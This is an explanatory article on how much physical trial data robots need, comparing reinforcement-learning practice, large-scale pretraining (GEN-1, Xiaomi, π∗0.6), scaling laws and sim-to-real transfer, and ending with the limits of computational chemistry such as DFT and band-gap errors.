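Training also requires a way to judge success. In seven of the eight tasks in *RL-100*, a person watched the robot and pressed a key when it finished. The eighth, the block task, used a formula that penalised distance from the slot, a stationary block and jerky movements. Gao and colleagues calculated rewards from the robot's estimate of the ball's position. This sometimes registered goals that had not happened, so they counted the real goals separately. In Physical Atari, the game keeps score and restarts by itself, so nobody has to judge success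 or reset the task. Towel folding has no built-in score or automatic reset, and *RL-100* describes resets as a practical bottleneck.

Equipment wears out during practice. Before their robot could run unattended for weeks, Javed and colleagues had to replace plastic gears with metal ones, glue in the screws that kept coming loose, and slow the movements that were wearing out the joystick.

Choosing between versions of a policy also takes robot time. Ankile and colleagues looked for a way to pick the best version from stored data, without running each one. The estimates from one approach correlated moderately (0.54) with real success across 16 old policies, but they were often higher for one version when robot tests showed almost no difference, so the researchers went back to testing on the arm. For the pen task, they recorded 91 minutes of demonstrations and practice for their method and 367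 minutes of tests across the three methods they compared.

### Why the range of starting positions matters

Many of the fastest results come from robots that always face nearly the same situation. Ankile and colleagues compiled how much the object's position and angle varied in earlier studies. In HIL-SERL's cable-clipping task, the position varied by 4 centimetres in each direction and the angle by 10 degrees. The range in their own nut task is about 2,600 times as large, not counting changes in the peg's position. A robot that had to practise separately in every region the size of the cable-clipping range would need thousands of hours. Theirs reached a 72% success rate after 350 attempts, so it evidently applied much of what it learned in one position to others.

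They tested the effect of range more directly in simulation. In the narrow version of the square-nut task, the nut's position varied by up to 11.5 centimetres along one direction and hardly at all along the other, and the peg stayed fixed. In the broad version, the nut could lie anywhere in an area of 23 by 51 centimetres, and the peg moved too. RLPD reached 84% on the narrow version and 0% on the broad one. With an operator helping, HIL-SERL reached 94% on the narrow version and 2% on the broad one. The broad run lasted 500,000 steps, or nearly seven hours of simulated movement.

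This comparison has weaknesses. Ankile and colleagues adapted HIL-SERL to the simulator themselves, ran it once on each version, and were comparing it with their own method. HIL-SERL's developers might have got better results. But a drop from 94% to 2% is too large for ordinary variation between runs to explain, and RLPD showed the same pattern over five runs.

A different method, from *Mulligan*, learned the broad version, reaching 86% success after 200 demonstrations and 300 supervised attempts, which together contain less than an hour of movement. It trains the policy only on what the human operator did. It trains a value estimate on all the data, including failures, and uses it to choose the most promising of several movements that the policy proposes. On the narrow version, the same method passed 93% after 100 demonstrations and 100 supervised attempts. So even with a method suited to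 wide ranges, the broad task took at least two and a half times as many demonstrations and attempts combined to reach a lower success rate.

*RL-100* shows that robots can become highly reliable over wide ranges of starting conditions if they get enough practice. In one task, a block could start anywhere in an area of 55 by 60 centimetres, at any angle, and had to fit a slot with 3 millimetres to spare on each side. The robot took 17.5 hours to reach 50 successes out of 50. However, a stated range can exaggerate how much the starting conditions actually vary. In the box-folding task, the cardboard could lie anywhere in an area of 75 by 55 centimetres, but most demonstrations started within 30 degrees of the ideal angle. The finished policy still succeeded 90% of the time with unfamiliar box shapes at angles far outside that range.

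Other changes required new practice. When Lei and colleagues gave the pouring robot a different container, one to three hours of extra training brought it to only 60%. Javed and colleagues moved trained policies to a second robot built from the same design, and performance fell on all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. Continued training on the second robot improved the results. A short training time may therefore apply only to the machine that was trained, and others of the same design may need some practice too.

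### Getting from 90% to 99%

Practice becomes less productive as a robot improves, because the robot makes fewer mistakes to learn from. If fixing a weakness takes ten failed attempts, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time needs about 100 attempts to collect them, while one that succeeds 99% of the time needs about 1,000.

*RL-100* shows this slowdown. Offline practice raised average success by 24 percentage points in 6.8 hours per task, or about 17 minutes per point. The final stage added 8.2 points in 5.3 hours, or about 39 minutes per point. The two stages used different methods, which may account for some of the difference.

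Ankile and colleagues measured a similar slowdown with a single method on the narrow nut task. Success was 79.0% after the demonstrations, then 93.5%, 95.3% and 96.4% after successive rounds of 100 attempts. The first round removed more than two-thirds of the failures, and each later round removed about a quarter of those that remained. At that rate, reaching 99% would take about five more rounds, or roughly 900 attempts in total, including the demonstrations. Progress can also stall much earlier, as on the real rope task, where the robot succeeded in 17 of 50 tests after both 500 and 600 attempts.

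Researchers can avoid some of this slowdown by choosing where practice starts. Ankile and colleagues found that failures cluster in certain starting positions. One of their policies succeeded 86% of the time overall, but 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. It therefore failed on about 53% of attempts in that quarter and less than 1% elsewhere. An attempt that starts in that quarter is nearly four times as likely to fail as one that starts from a random position.

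In each round of their method, the operator returns to positions where the policy has just failed, then uses the remaining attempts on positions far from any already tried. If the policy made a serious mistake, such as dropping the pen, the operator also demonstrates the whole task from the same start. Otherwise the robot would learn how to pick up a dropped pen but not how to avoid dropping it.

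Choosing the starts raised final success on the pen task from 42% with random starts to 64%, and also using the value estimate to select movements raised it to 76%. The combined gains on the nut and rope tasks were 10 and 16 points, and chance could explain either gain in a test of 50 attempts. When the researchers pooled all rounds, choosing the starts improved success by 6 to 12 points on every task. Some of the improvement may come from extra human input, since the operator controlled the arm for 19% more recorded frames on the pen task than with random starts.

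The method also depends on recreating failures. An operator can put a pen back where the robot dropped it, but failures caused by a passing shadow or a slightly worn gripper are much harder to repeat. For those, the robot has to keep practising until they happen again.

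## How much does data from other tasks reduce that practice?

Pretraining can cut the robot data needed for some new tasks to about an hour. The robotics company Generalist reports in *GEN-1* (2026) that its robots reached 99% success on selected tasks with that much data, after their model had learned from more than 500,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects. The robots still depended on a great deal of data, but most of it came from people and can be reused for many tasks, so the average amount needed per task falls as more tasks use it.

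### How a pretrained model learns a new task

A robot model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns camera images into movements. During pretraining, the software compares the movement the model predicts for a moment in a recording with the one the person or robot made, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Each adjustment is a **gradient step**. Over many tasks, the weights come to reflect what those tasks have in common, such as how to line up a gripper with an edge.

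To teach the model a new task, engineers **fine-tune** it by continuing the same process on a small set of examples of that task. The examples only have to teach the model what is particular to the task, not how to grasp.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a model trained in three stages. The model first trained on over 100,000 hours of recordings of people doing tasks with handheld grippers. It then learned to control robot arms and follow instructions from about 10,000 more hours of data, mostly from robots. Finally, Xiaomi fine-tuned it on four new tasks, including refilling a printer and loading a washing machine, with an average of nine hours of data per task. It succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence that was fine-tuned on the same tasks. Each model made 40 attempts,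 so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But Xiaomi ran the test, and its model had already trained on over 7,200 hours of data from the company's own robots.

Pretraining can help a robot learn a task even when the pretraining data shows no robots or movement. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a robot that learned to pour water using an image model pretrained on ordinary pictures scored 0.90 out of 1. With the same demonstrations but no pretraining, it scored 0.03. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), a simulated robot had five demonstrations per task, and replacing its pretrained model of 2 billion parameters with one of 552 billion raised its success rate from 39.4% to 77.4%. The larger model's advantage generally shrank as the number of demonstrations grew, which suggests that pretraining and demonstrations partly substitute for each other.

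### Generalist's results

Generalist has published results for three models. The first, described in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025), was pretrained on 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and other workplaces. More pretraining raised success rates even when the company fine-tuned the model on only 5.6 hours of task data. But the highest rates, up to 99%, came from combining all the pretraining with more than 550 hours of task data.

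For GEN-1, released in April 2026, the company used recordings from cheap devices that people wore while working. The model had never controlled a robot before fine-tuning, so the hour of robot data had to teach it both the machine and the task. Generalist compared three models on three tasks:

| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
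| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is the clearest evidence that pretraining helps, because the two models share a design. The rise to 99% is harder to interpret because GEN-1 had new training methods, including reinforcement learning and human guidance, as well as more data and computing power than GEN-0.

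The company also chose which tasks to publish, and it acknowledges that some others did not reach 99%. It does not give the number of test attempts behind each percentage, but it reports long runs without human intervention, such as packing 100 phones. By the 3/n rule, 100 successes support a reliability of about 97%, if every phone was packed correctly and the company did not pick its best run.

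An hour of data can also contain many examples. GEN-0 took about 34 seconds to fold a box, and at that pace an hour holds about 100 folds. Lei and colleagues' robots started with a similar number of demonstrations per task and still failed about a third of the time before practising, although on different tasks.

GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, needed far less. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) reports tests of the model on ten short tasks, such as opening zips, unscrewing jar lids and taking money out of a wallet. When engineers put one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into the model's memory, which can hold 30 seconds of recent experience, the robot succeeded 59% of the time. Ten gradient steps on five minutes of data (about 50 demonstrations) raised the average to 83%.

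The single demonstration does not change the model's weights, so, as eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* (2026) points out, the model does not learn the skill permanently. Even the ten gradient steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist compares the process to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

If that is right, the 59% mainly reflects how much of each task the model had learned during more than eight months of pretraining. The company says it did not build the test tasks into the pretraining data. But people often open zips and jars, so a large archive of everyday activity probably contains similar movements.

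One of the company's examples is harder to explain this way. After five minutes of demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot used a dustpan to lift the block and tip it in. A search of nearly 1.9 million recorded scenes found nothing closely resembling this. The example shows that the model can improvise, but the company doesn't report how often the dustpan method succeeds.

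These figures all come from the company. Humanoid.guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* (2026) notes that the announcement offered no independent validation, and there appears to be no published outside test of the earlier models either. Other developers have found the same general pattern. In *SWAM* (2026), for example, a model without video pretraining scored 0% on every real-world task, including folding towels and stacking cups. This supports the claim that pretraining matters a great deal, but doesn't confirm that an hour of practice is enough to reach 99%.

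### Why harder tasks still need practice

A robot that only imitates people tends to fail on long tasks because its mistakes build up. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains that a small error, such as a slightly crooked grasp, puts the robot in a situation the demonstrations did not cover, where it is more likely to make a larger error. More demonstrations of perfect work do little to help, because they don't show how to recover.

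The company's method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, corrections and practice. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied it to a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. They first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of the new task. The robot then attempted the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who took over when it made a mistake. People marked each attempt as a success or failure.

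A success mark does not reveal which movements helped. If the robot grips the handle of a coffee filter at the wrong angle, it may fail only later, when it tries to lock the filter into the machine. RECAP therefore trains a **value function**, a second model that looks at the situation and estimates how many more steps the robot needs to finish. A step lasts a fiftieth of a second. The software judges each movement by comparing the estimate before it with the estimate 50 steps later:

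advantage = (steps remaining before) − (steps remaining after) − 50

Suppose the value function estimates 500 remaining steps when the robot reaches for the filter. If it estimates 430 one second (50 steps) later, the advantage is 500 − 430 − 50 = 20, so the movement saved 20 steps. If it estimates 470, the advantage is −20. A bad grip can therefore get a low score before it causes a failure, if the value function has learned to recognise bad grips.

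In most tasks, the software then labels roughly the best 40% of movements from each round of practice as positive and the rest as negative, but it always labels human corrections as positive. The model trains on all the data, with these labels as an extra input. When the robot goes to work, the software always supplies the positive label to prompt the model for the kind of movement that helped. This way the model can learn from failed attempts without copying them.

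| Task | Attempts after the first fine-tuning | Effect of this practice | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 alone | 50% more completed per hour | Over 90% |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | More than twice as many per hour, about half the failures | Below 90% |
| Making a double espresso | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | More than twice as many per hour, about half the failures | Over 90% |
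| Assembling boxes | 1,200 alone, 720 with corrections | Twice as many per hour | About 90% each for folding and labelling |

The espresso task had a limit of 200 seconds, so the 843 attempts behind these gains could have taken up to about 47 hours of robot time. Many attempts were probably shorter, but the total was still likely far more than the hour Generalist reports. Making espresso involves grinding, tamping and pouring, which may explain much of the difference.

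Even at 90% success, a café making 200 drinks a day would have 20 failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, but that run may have included failed drinks. Most of the box failures were timeouts, which may be less serious than dropped or damaged boxes.

The paper's main text and appendix describe some of the data differently. The main text describes the 1,200 box attempts as the robot's own, while the appendix calls them demonstrations. In a separate experiment, the robot reached 97% success at folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up. The main text attributes this to two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, but the appendix lists about 1,000 attempts by the robot alone and 658 with corrections. If the appendix is right, the result does not show that practice alone can remove a bad habit. Peer reviewers accepted the paper for the conference Robotics: Science and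 Systems (2026), but reviewers do not normally repeat robot experiments.

### How much does more data help?

Researchers describe the benefit of more data with **scaling laws**, which are curves fitted to results from datasets of different sizes. Many of them are power laws. If n is the amount of data, the remaining error is

error = b × n^(−a)

where a and b are constants estimated from the experiments. Each doubling of the data then removes the same fraction of the remaining error, so the absolute gains get smaller.

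The kind of data matters as much as the amount. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* draws on more than 15,000 attempts by real robots, each trained on a single task. Performance in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects followed a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 16 places and 64 objects, performance levelled off at about 800 demonstrations, although the researchers had collected more than 6,400.

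"Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation" recommends recording 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each place. Robots trained this way succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts at four tasks in new places. For two of the tasks, four people collected all the data in one afternoon.

High reliability would take many more demonstrations. Training on demonstrations from the 32 places gave a score of 0.93 for placing a computer mouse on its mat. The fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, which at 50 demonstrations each is nearly 60,000 demonstrations of one simple task. The researchers did not test this prediction, which extends the curve to 37 times as many places as they used.

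Pretraining on many tasks shows the same diminishing returns. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports how often a model succeeded in unfamiliar homes, without fine-tuning for those homes, after different amounts of pretraining with handheld grippers:

| Hours of gripper recordings | Average success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

The last doubling of the data cut failures by about a fifth, from 31% to 25%. If every later doubling did the same, reaching 99% success would take 15 more doublings, or about 650 million hours. This is a rough extrapolation from a single doubling, and larger models would help too, since Xiaomi's largest reached 79% with the same data. But it suggests why developers still collect data for each task, because a few hours on the right task can help more than thousands of hours on others.

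Generalist fitted a power law of this type to GEN-0, using the number of recorded movements as the amount of data. But the error in its formula measures how far the model's predicted movements are from the movements people made, not how often the robot fails. A robot can let go of a cup at the wrong moment even if its model has a low average error. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* found that this kind of error often doesn't match real performance. By contrast, *UniWAM* (2026) found that a similar measure closely tracked success on real robots as pretraining grew from 250 to 5,000 hours. How well the error tracks success probably depends on the model and the task, so predicted success rates need checking on real robots.

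Other recent results also show that more robot data keeps helping, at least up to the amounts tested. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports steady improvement as data from nine types of robot increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

Video of people is less dependable. In *UniWAM*, it started to help only once the dataset reached 1,000 hours. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) compared ways of labelling such video for a robot that succeeded 55% of the time without it. With labels that described hand motion, success rose to 75% at 3,000 hours, then fell back to 55% at 5,000. With labels learned by a separate model, it rose to 80% at 3,000 hours and 85% at 5,000. Each figure comes from only 60 attempts, so some of the fall may be chance, but the extra 2,000 hours did not guarantee an improvement.

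### Spreading 500,000 hours over many tasks

If n tasks share H hours of pretraining data and each also needs h hours of its own, the average cost per task is H/n + h. For 500,000 shared hours and one hour per task:

| Number of tasks | Shared hours per task | Robot hours per task | Total per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 1 | 50,001 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 501 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The longest practice time in the previous section was about 25 hours for one skill. Pretraining saves 24 of those hours, so it reduces the total hours only if more than about 20,800 tasks share the data (500,000 / 24). For skills that a robot can learn in two hours, more than 500,000 tasks would have to share it.

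This comparison treats all hours as equal, which understates the value of pretraining. A person can wear a recording device while doing a normal job, but robot practice occupies a robot and often an operator. If a recorded hour costs a tenth as much as a robot hour, the break-even point falls from 20,800 tasks to about 2,080. Many people can also record at the same time. Generalist was already collecting over 10,000 hours a week in 2025, enough to reach 500,000 hours in less than a year. The company can also reuse the recordings to train later models.

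The bottom row of the table is hypothetical, because nobody has shown that one model can learn 100,000 tasks from an hour each. Generalist demonstrated six tasks when it released GEN-1. If only those six benefited from the pretraining, each task's share would be about 83,000 hours.

One hour is the right figure for a company that already has the model and wants to add a simple task similar to those in the recordings. The company doesn't have to collect the 500,000 hours again, and copying the model costs almost nothing.

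The figure does not measure how much experience a robot needs in total. Nor is it evidence that pretrained models learn more efficiently than the plug robot, which had no such archive of recordings. It may also be far too low for tasks as long as making espresso, or for materials that behave unlike anything in the recordings.

It also leaves out testing. Demonstrating 99% reliability would take 299 folds without a failure, or about another hour at GEN-1's pace of about 12 seconds per box.

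## How far can simulation replace physical trials?

Simulated practice costs far less than robot practice or recordings of people at work. *MorFiC* (2026) trained a policy for four-legged robots on 400 million simulated time steps of 5 milliseconds each, equivalent to 23 days of walking, in about two hours on a laptop's graphics processor. Such practice is useful only if what works in the simulator also works on a physical robot, which depends largely on what the robot has to touch.

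### What a simulator can add to existing knowledge

Engineers build a conventional simulator from known laws. They enter the equations of motion and the mass, size and friction of each part, and the computer repeatedly calculates what happens over the next few milliseconds. This adds no new measurements, but it can work out consequences that nobody has worked out before. For example, engineers can use a simulator to search for how five fingers should move to turn a block over, which Newton's laws don't specify.

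A **world model** is a learned dynamics model, like the one that predicted the ball's position for the goal-scoring robot. Developers fit it to recordings, often of robots at work. Many recent world models output their predictions as video. A world model can reproduce behaviour that is hard to capture in equations, such as how a towel crumples, if the recordings contain enough examples. In situations unlike those in the recordings, it may generate convincing video of something physically impossible.

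Both kinds of simulator differ from reality, but the difference does not always matter. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap:

performance gap = |J_sim − J_real|

Here J_sim and J_real are a policy's expected total reward in the simulator and on the robot. The paper argues that an exact simulator is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can tolerate some differences. But a small performance gap is not enough on its own, since a policy that always fails in both places has a gap of zero.

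### OpenAI's robot hand

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known early example of moving a skill from simulation to hardware. OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one target position after another without dropping it.

The simulated hand was adjusted to match the real one but was still a rough copy. The simulator treated the soft fingertips as rigid and turned each joint directly, whereas the real hand pulls its joints with tendons.

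They then used **domain randomisation**, training the policy on many versions of the simulator with different physical properties. At the start of each simulated attempt, the software drew new values for the properties the researchers were unsure about. Masses varied from 50% to 150% of the estimated value, friction from 70% to 130%, and joint damping from 30% to 300%. The software also added delays, sensor noise and small random pushes. The policy learned to maximise its average reward over all these versions, so if the real hand behaves like one of them, or like something in between, the policy has already been trained for it.

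Randomisation made training much slower. The policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience, which took 50 hours to compute, compared with about 3 years and 1.5 hours without randomisation.

The researchers then tested the policies on the physical hand, 10 times each. The fully randomised policy made a median of 13 successful rotations in a row, compared with the maximum of 50 in simulation. A policy trained without randomisation made a median of zero. Some failures came from unmodelled details, such as a screw hole in the hand that caught the edge of the object.

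Memory also improved performance on the physical hand, where policies without it achieved a median of only 3 to 3.5 rotations. A policy with memory can use its first few movements to infer the physical conditions it is operating in. After five seconds of simulated handling, the policy's internal state was enough to predict, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Such a policy still learns from physical experience, but it does so within seconds, during the attempt.

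The final step is to correct the simulator using real data. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands and found that the joints moved differently. They added tendons and pulleys to the simulated hand and tuned it to match the real hand's recorded movements more closely.

Software also adjusted the randomisation ranges automatically. It started from the calibrated values, widened a range when the policy did well at its edge, and narrowed it when the policy did badly there. On the block task, the policy trained this way averaged 13.3 rotations on the physical hand, compared with 2.7 for a policy trained for the same time with hand-picked ranges.

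Randomisation was even more important for the vision model that located the Rubik's cube. Without it, the model misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4 degrees in simulated images and 129 degrees in real ones, which is no better than random guessing (about 126 degrees). With randomisation, the average error was 7 degrees in simulated images and 8 degrees in real ones.

The cube policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, more than 200 times as long as the recordings behind GEN-1. In 10 physical tests, it completed a sequence with 15 face rotations six times and one with 26 rotations twice. Two successes in 10 tests are compatible with a true success rate between about 6% and 51%. These tests used a cube with sensors inside. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the longer sequence.

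The ten tests per policy also leave out much of the physical experience, which went into choosing the simulator's settings. For the 2018 result, the researchers spent months repeatedly changing the simulator and checking the effect on the hand. The settings they chose suited that version of the hand. When they modified the hand and ran the same policy again in 2019, the policy's average fell from 18.8 rotations to 4.0.

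### Why walking transfers well

Walking robots have since become the clearest success for simulated training. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that two models of humanoid robot learned to follow speed commands in 15 minutes of training. The simulation included pushes, delayed commands, and changes in mass and friction. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained in simulation ran on a physical humanoid with no further training. The physical robot couldn't measure its own speed directly, so the policy had to estimate it from recent movements.

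A robot that trains only in simulation can still depend on physical data, because designing its training takes knowledge of the particular machine. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a four-legged robot whose policy had significant trouble on hardware until the researchers added a model of how its motors respond. In *HuMBLE* (2026), the researchers randomised joint friction during training because the ankles of the humanoid Atlas R1 tended to stick before moving.

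Randomisation ranges that are too narrow can exclude the real robot's properties, while ranges that are too wide can make a policy overcautious or unstable, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025). *PolySim* (2025) instead trains one policy in several simulators, so that the policy can't rely on the errors of any one of them.

Walking probably transfers well from simulation to real robots because the robot mostly touches just the ground, and engineers can measure its body in advance. The robot also corrects its balance many times a second, so it can recover from a slightly wrong step.

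### Why handling objects is harder

Simulators poorly model the contact between a robot and the objects it handles. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and surfaces alternate between sticking, slipping and separating. Simulators simplify this behavior to keep the calculations fast, for example by treating contact as occurring at a single point. This can produce forces that don't exist in reality and grasps that fail on the real robot.

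Small errors matter because sticking and slipping have such different consequences. Suppose a finger presses on a block with a force of 10 newtons, and something pulls the block sideways with 4.8 newtons. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, friction can resist up to 5 newtons and the block stays still. If it is 0.45, the limit is 4.5 newtons and the block slides, so a 10% error in the coefficient changes the outcome.

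Some contact tasks still transfer from simulation to physical robots, such as the insertions that the *InsertAnything* policy learned entirely in simulation. Rigid parts are easier to simulate than towels or rope, and a policy that reacts to contact doesn't need to predict it exactly.

### Practising inside a learned model

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned model with a conventional simulator. A policy first learned from demonstrations, then one copy practised in the learned model and another in the simulator. The learned model needed only an image of the scene and an instruction. It generated video of the predicted results of the policy's actions, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, judged whether the robot in the video had completed the task.

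The software ran eight imagined attempts from each starting image and scored each one relative to the group:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight results. If two attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5, so training makes the successful movements more likely. If all eight fail, they provide no training signal.

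They then tested each policy on physical robots, with 50 attempts per task:

| Task | Demonstrations only | Plus practice in the conventional simulator | Plus practice in the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put a toy eggplant in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put a toy eggplant in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 28.5% | 45% | 67.5% |

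Practice in either the learned model or the conventional simulator helped on average, and the learned model helped more on three of the four tasks. The simulator had the advantage of including replicas of the test scenes, but the policy succeeded so rarely in it that the researchers had to reward partial progress instead of success. The two copies of the policy were therefore trained with different reward signals. The learned model had also been trained on a large collection of recordings from real robots, so the result is evidence for reusing physical data through a learned model, not for doing without physical data.

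In a further experiment, which came closer to learning without trials, the researchers gave the learned model one image of each test scene and let the policy practise in the model from that image. Success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, although performance on other tasks generally fell. A single image and a large body of earlier data replaced physical practice in the drawer scene.

*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a learned model to supplement a robot arm's physical practice on five tasks, including inserting a block and moving a ring from one pillar to another. While the arm practised, the software slightly varied stretches of its real movements. The learned model generated video of what the altered movements would have done, and a reward model labelled each one a success or a failure. Generated examples made up at most 30% of the training data, and less while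 the policy was still uncertain.

| | Physical practice only | With generated experience |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 56% | 82% |
| Average training time | 83 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Inserting a block | 63% after 60 minutes | 95% after 30 minutes |
| Moving a ring | 10% after 140 minutes | 42% after 120 minutes |

Xue and colleagues describe the shorter training time as a 23% reduction in physical interaction. The reduction was largest for insertion and much smaller for the hardest tasks. The comparison method, HIL-SERL, scored far higher on its own developers' tasks, so it may have underperformed here. Chance also seems to have affected the results. On the insertion task, removing one of two safeguards against bad generated data cut success to 61% or 76%, depending on which was removed, but removing both cut it only to 86%.

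The learned model needed failures as well as successes in its training data. Trained only on human demonstrations of the tasks, it produced poor video. Adding the robot's own attempts cut the average squared error in its images by a factor of about 87. Policies that then practised only inside this model averaged 69% success after about nine hours of computing per task. That was better than physical practice alone in this study, but training the model had already required the robot's physical attempts.

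Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, improved a policy without any new robot practice. Their policy generated movements and a video of the task it was meant to complete. A separate learned model predicted the results of those movements, and training rewarded movements whose predicted results matched the video and the final goal. Average success on four real tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. The researchers had first collected 40 to 200 demonstrations for each task.

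### Calculating chemistry instead of measuring it

The laws that govern chemistry are much better known than those that govern the friction of a plug. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave in ordinary matter, so chemists could in principle calculate most properties of a material without making it, if they had enough computing power.

The equation's solution, the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. On a grid with 10 points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, two electrons have a million joint arrangements, and N electrons have 10^(3N). A sodium atom and a chlorine atom together have 28 electrons, so they have 10^84 arrangements, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

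**Density functional theory** (DFT) avoids this by working with the electron density, which is the average concentration of electrons at each point. On the same grid, the density takes only 1,000 numbers, regardless of how many electrons there are. DFT divides the energy into four parts:

E = T + V + U + E_xc

T is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they did not interact, V is their attraction to the nuclei, and U is their average repulsion from each other. E_xc covers everything else, including the way electrons avoid one another. Physicists have proved that an exact formula for E_xc exists, but nobody knows a usable one. The simplest approximation treats the electron density around each point as uniform.

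Band gaps show how large the resulting errors can be. A material's band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, and it determines, for example, the colour of an LED. The simplest form of DFT often gives half the measured value or less. A method called GW needs more computation and does much better, but when van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev tested an advanced version in 2006, it was still wrong by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Researchers have refined these methods since, but no general method is guaranteed to be accurate to within 1% for every new material.

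### Can more intelligence overcome these limits?

Some sceptics of rapid AI progress think these errors limit any system that only computes. An AI system can learn the equations by reading, but solving them exactly would take too long, so it has to approximate. For an unfamiliar kind of material, it can't be sure how large the error is without a measurement. Errors also build up when a design has several stages. If each of five stages has an 80% chance of working at the first attempt, the whole design has a 33% chance.

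The system also needs data on the impurities and temperature of the sample it is modeling, because a calculation for pure silicon may not describe a real piece of silicon. Cooling silicon from room temperature to near absolute zero changes its band gap by about 4%, so even an exact calculation would not predict the band gap to within 1% if the sample's temperature were unknown. On this argument, a system trying to build something new at the molecular level would have to run experiments, which take time.

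The main reply is that approximations can improve without new experiments. **Machine-learned potentials** are models that predict the energy of a group of atoms, and the forces on them, from their positions. Developers train them on results from density functional theory (DFT), and they run far faster than DFT, which makes larger simulations possible. Meta's Open Molecules 2025 dataset contains more than 100 million DFT calculations for training them. However, these models also reproduce the errors of the DFT calculations they were trained on.

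Microsoft's Skala, announced in 2025, addresses those errors with a neural network that supplies E_xc. Its developers trained it on wavefunction calculations, which are very accurate but computationally demanding. They report that it predicts the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms with errors of about 1 kilocalorie per mole, using about as much computation as the simpler forms of DFT. So a system can sometimes correct a fast approximation with a more accurate calculation instead of a measurement.

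That accuracy is good enough for many purposes but not all. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 5. Small molecules are also the easiest case, because the calculations that need the most computing power are practical only for them.

Faster computers help some methods much more than others:

| Method | How the cost typically grows with size N | Increase in size from 1,000 times more computing |
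|---|---|---|
| Machine-learned potential | N | 1,000 times |
| DFT | N³ | 10 times |
| GW | N⁴ | 5.6 times |
| CCSD(T), a standard accurate method for small molecules | N⁷ | 2.7 times |
| Full wavefunction on the grid above | 10^(3N) | One more electron |

The sceptics are right that computing power alone won't make exact calculations practical for large systems. But nobody has shown that useful answers need to be exact, or that today's approximations are close to the best possible. A rough calculation that correctly rules out 900 of 1,000 candidate materials saves 900 syntheses, even if it underestimates every band gap. The sceptics' argument is much stronger against plans that must work the first time than against research that can test its best candidates.

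### When can a simulated trial stand in for a real one?

A simulated trial can replace a physical one if the remaining uncertainty about the simulator doesn't affect the answer. Engineers can check this by varying the uncertain values. If a simulated robot inserts a plug at every plausible level of friction, nobody needs to measure the friction. But if it succeeds only at low friction, one measurement of the real plug is more useful than another million simulated attempts. This check doesn't cover effects that nobody thought to include, like the screw hole in OpenAI's robot hand, so someone must also have compared the simulator with reality under similar conditions.

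That comparison has to include the policies or designs that the search selects. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy can do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. The same thing happens when chemists screen materials. If they rank a million equally good materials using a calculation with random, normally distributed errors of 10%, the top material will look about 49% better than it is, because it had the luckiest error. Physical tests of the top candidates therefore become more important as the number of candidates grows.

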